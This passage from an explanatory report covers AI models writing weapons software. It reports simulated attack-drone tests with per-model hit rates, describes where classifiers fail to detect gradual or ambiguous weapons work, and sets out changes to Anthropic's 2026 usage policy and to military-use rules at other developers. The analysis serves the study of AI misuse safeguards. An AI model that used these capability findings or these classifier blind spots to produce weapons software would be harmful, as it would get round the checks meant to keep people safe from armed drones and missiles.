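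A single figure for both subjects could also be misleading. A classifier can often recognise a request for instructions to make a powerful explosive from one exchange, as with chemical weapons, but it can almost never tell from one exchange whether a request to tune a flight controller is for a weapon. Explosives classifiers could also wrongly interrupt mining and demolition engineers, while weapons classifiers could wrongly interrupt people who build drones. A useful test would include both groups and some long coding sessions whose purpose becomes clear only gradually.

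### How well models write weapons software

The same post describes simulated tests of how well models can write software for attack drones. In one, each model's software controlled 540 launches against a vehicle. Claude Opus 5's software hit the vehicle in 20% of launches, Mythos Preview's in 13%, Mythos 5's in 10%, the open model Kimi K3's in 1.6% and Claude Sonnet 5's in 0.7%. When the vehicle was parked and easy to see, Opus 5's software hit it 80% of the time. No model consistently solved the hardest versions, such as those with a camouflaged or evasive vehicle.

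The simulation was much simpler than a battlefield, and Anthropic didn't measure how much the models helped a person. But the models worked without the internet or a human partner, so Anthropic treats the scores as a minimum. The missile cell and the drone team both had people who could correct an agent's mistakes and test its work on real equipment.

The generally available Opus 5 did better on this test than the restricted Mythos models, which is a problem for a policy of keeping the most capable models from the public. As with protein design, much of the protection depends on Opus's own classifiers.

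Kimi K3 did poorly at hitting a vehicle but better at the easier task of dropping a load on a stationary target, where it got within five metres on 83% of simulated flights.

### Where policy draws the line

Even a classifier that detected weapons work perfectly would need a rule about which work to allow. Armed forces lawfully buy missiles and drones, and an engineer at an established defence manufacturer could produce a trace very similar to the Yemeni cell's.

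The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says most of the changes clarify existing rules, and that they draw on the weapons misuse of the past year. The previous weapons clause, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, already prohibited designing weapons and getting around regulations to acquire them. The new clause adds explicit bans on software and components for testing or operating weapons, and on arming drones and other unmanned vehicles. It also names export controls.

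Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) says the rule explicitly covers guidance and control software. The policy lists targeting, fire control and engagement as examples, but missile guidance clearly falls under software for operating a weapon.

The policy restricts uses of Claude rather than industries, so a missile manufacturer could presumably use Claude to run its payroll but not to work on its missiles. It also allows civilian drones, and Anthropic has tested how well models can fly one to find and follow something, a skill with both commercial uses and risks. If a model controls a drone where people may be present, and nobody approves its commands first, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the drone and stop it at any time. Limits on things like speed and operating area must also work independently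 of the model.

For some government customers, Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to the agency's mission and legal powers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy doesn't specify which weapons work, if any, these contracts allow. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reported in 2025 that the company's models for classified government work "refuse less". A government agency could therefore be allowed to produce the same code that a private company is prohibited from producing, and a classifier would need information about which contract applied.

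Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed publicly in February 2026 about limits on military use of Claude. In a statement that month, Anthropic (2026) said it had asked for two exceptions to lawful military use: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said it supported all other lawful national security uses, but that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The statement came after negotiations had stalled and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk.

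Under those exceptions, the Russian team's self-detonating drones would have been off limits even to the American military, while a guided rocket wouldn't necessarily have been. Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of military robots, pointed out in Scientific American that the Israeli military has reportedly used AI to generate huge lists of targets for a person to approve. Such a system automates much of the targeting, but it falls outside the narrow definition because it isn't fully autonomous. In an agent's trace, it might differ from a fully autonomous weapon by only a single approval step, and the code wouldn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

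Other developers have also changed their rules on military and weapons work. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its usage policies but still prohibited customers from using its services to develop weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons from its AI Principles. That pledge covered what Google itself would build, so dropping it didn't by itself permit Gemini users to design missiles.
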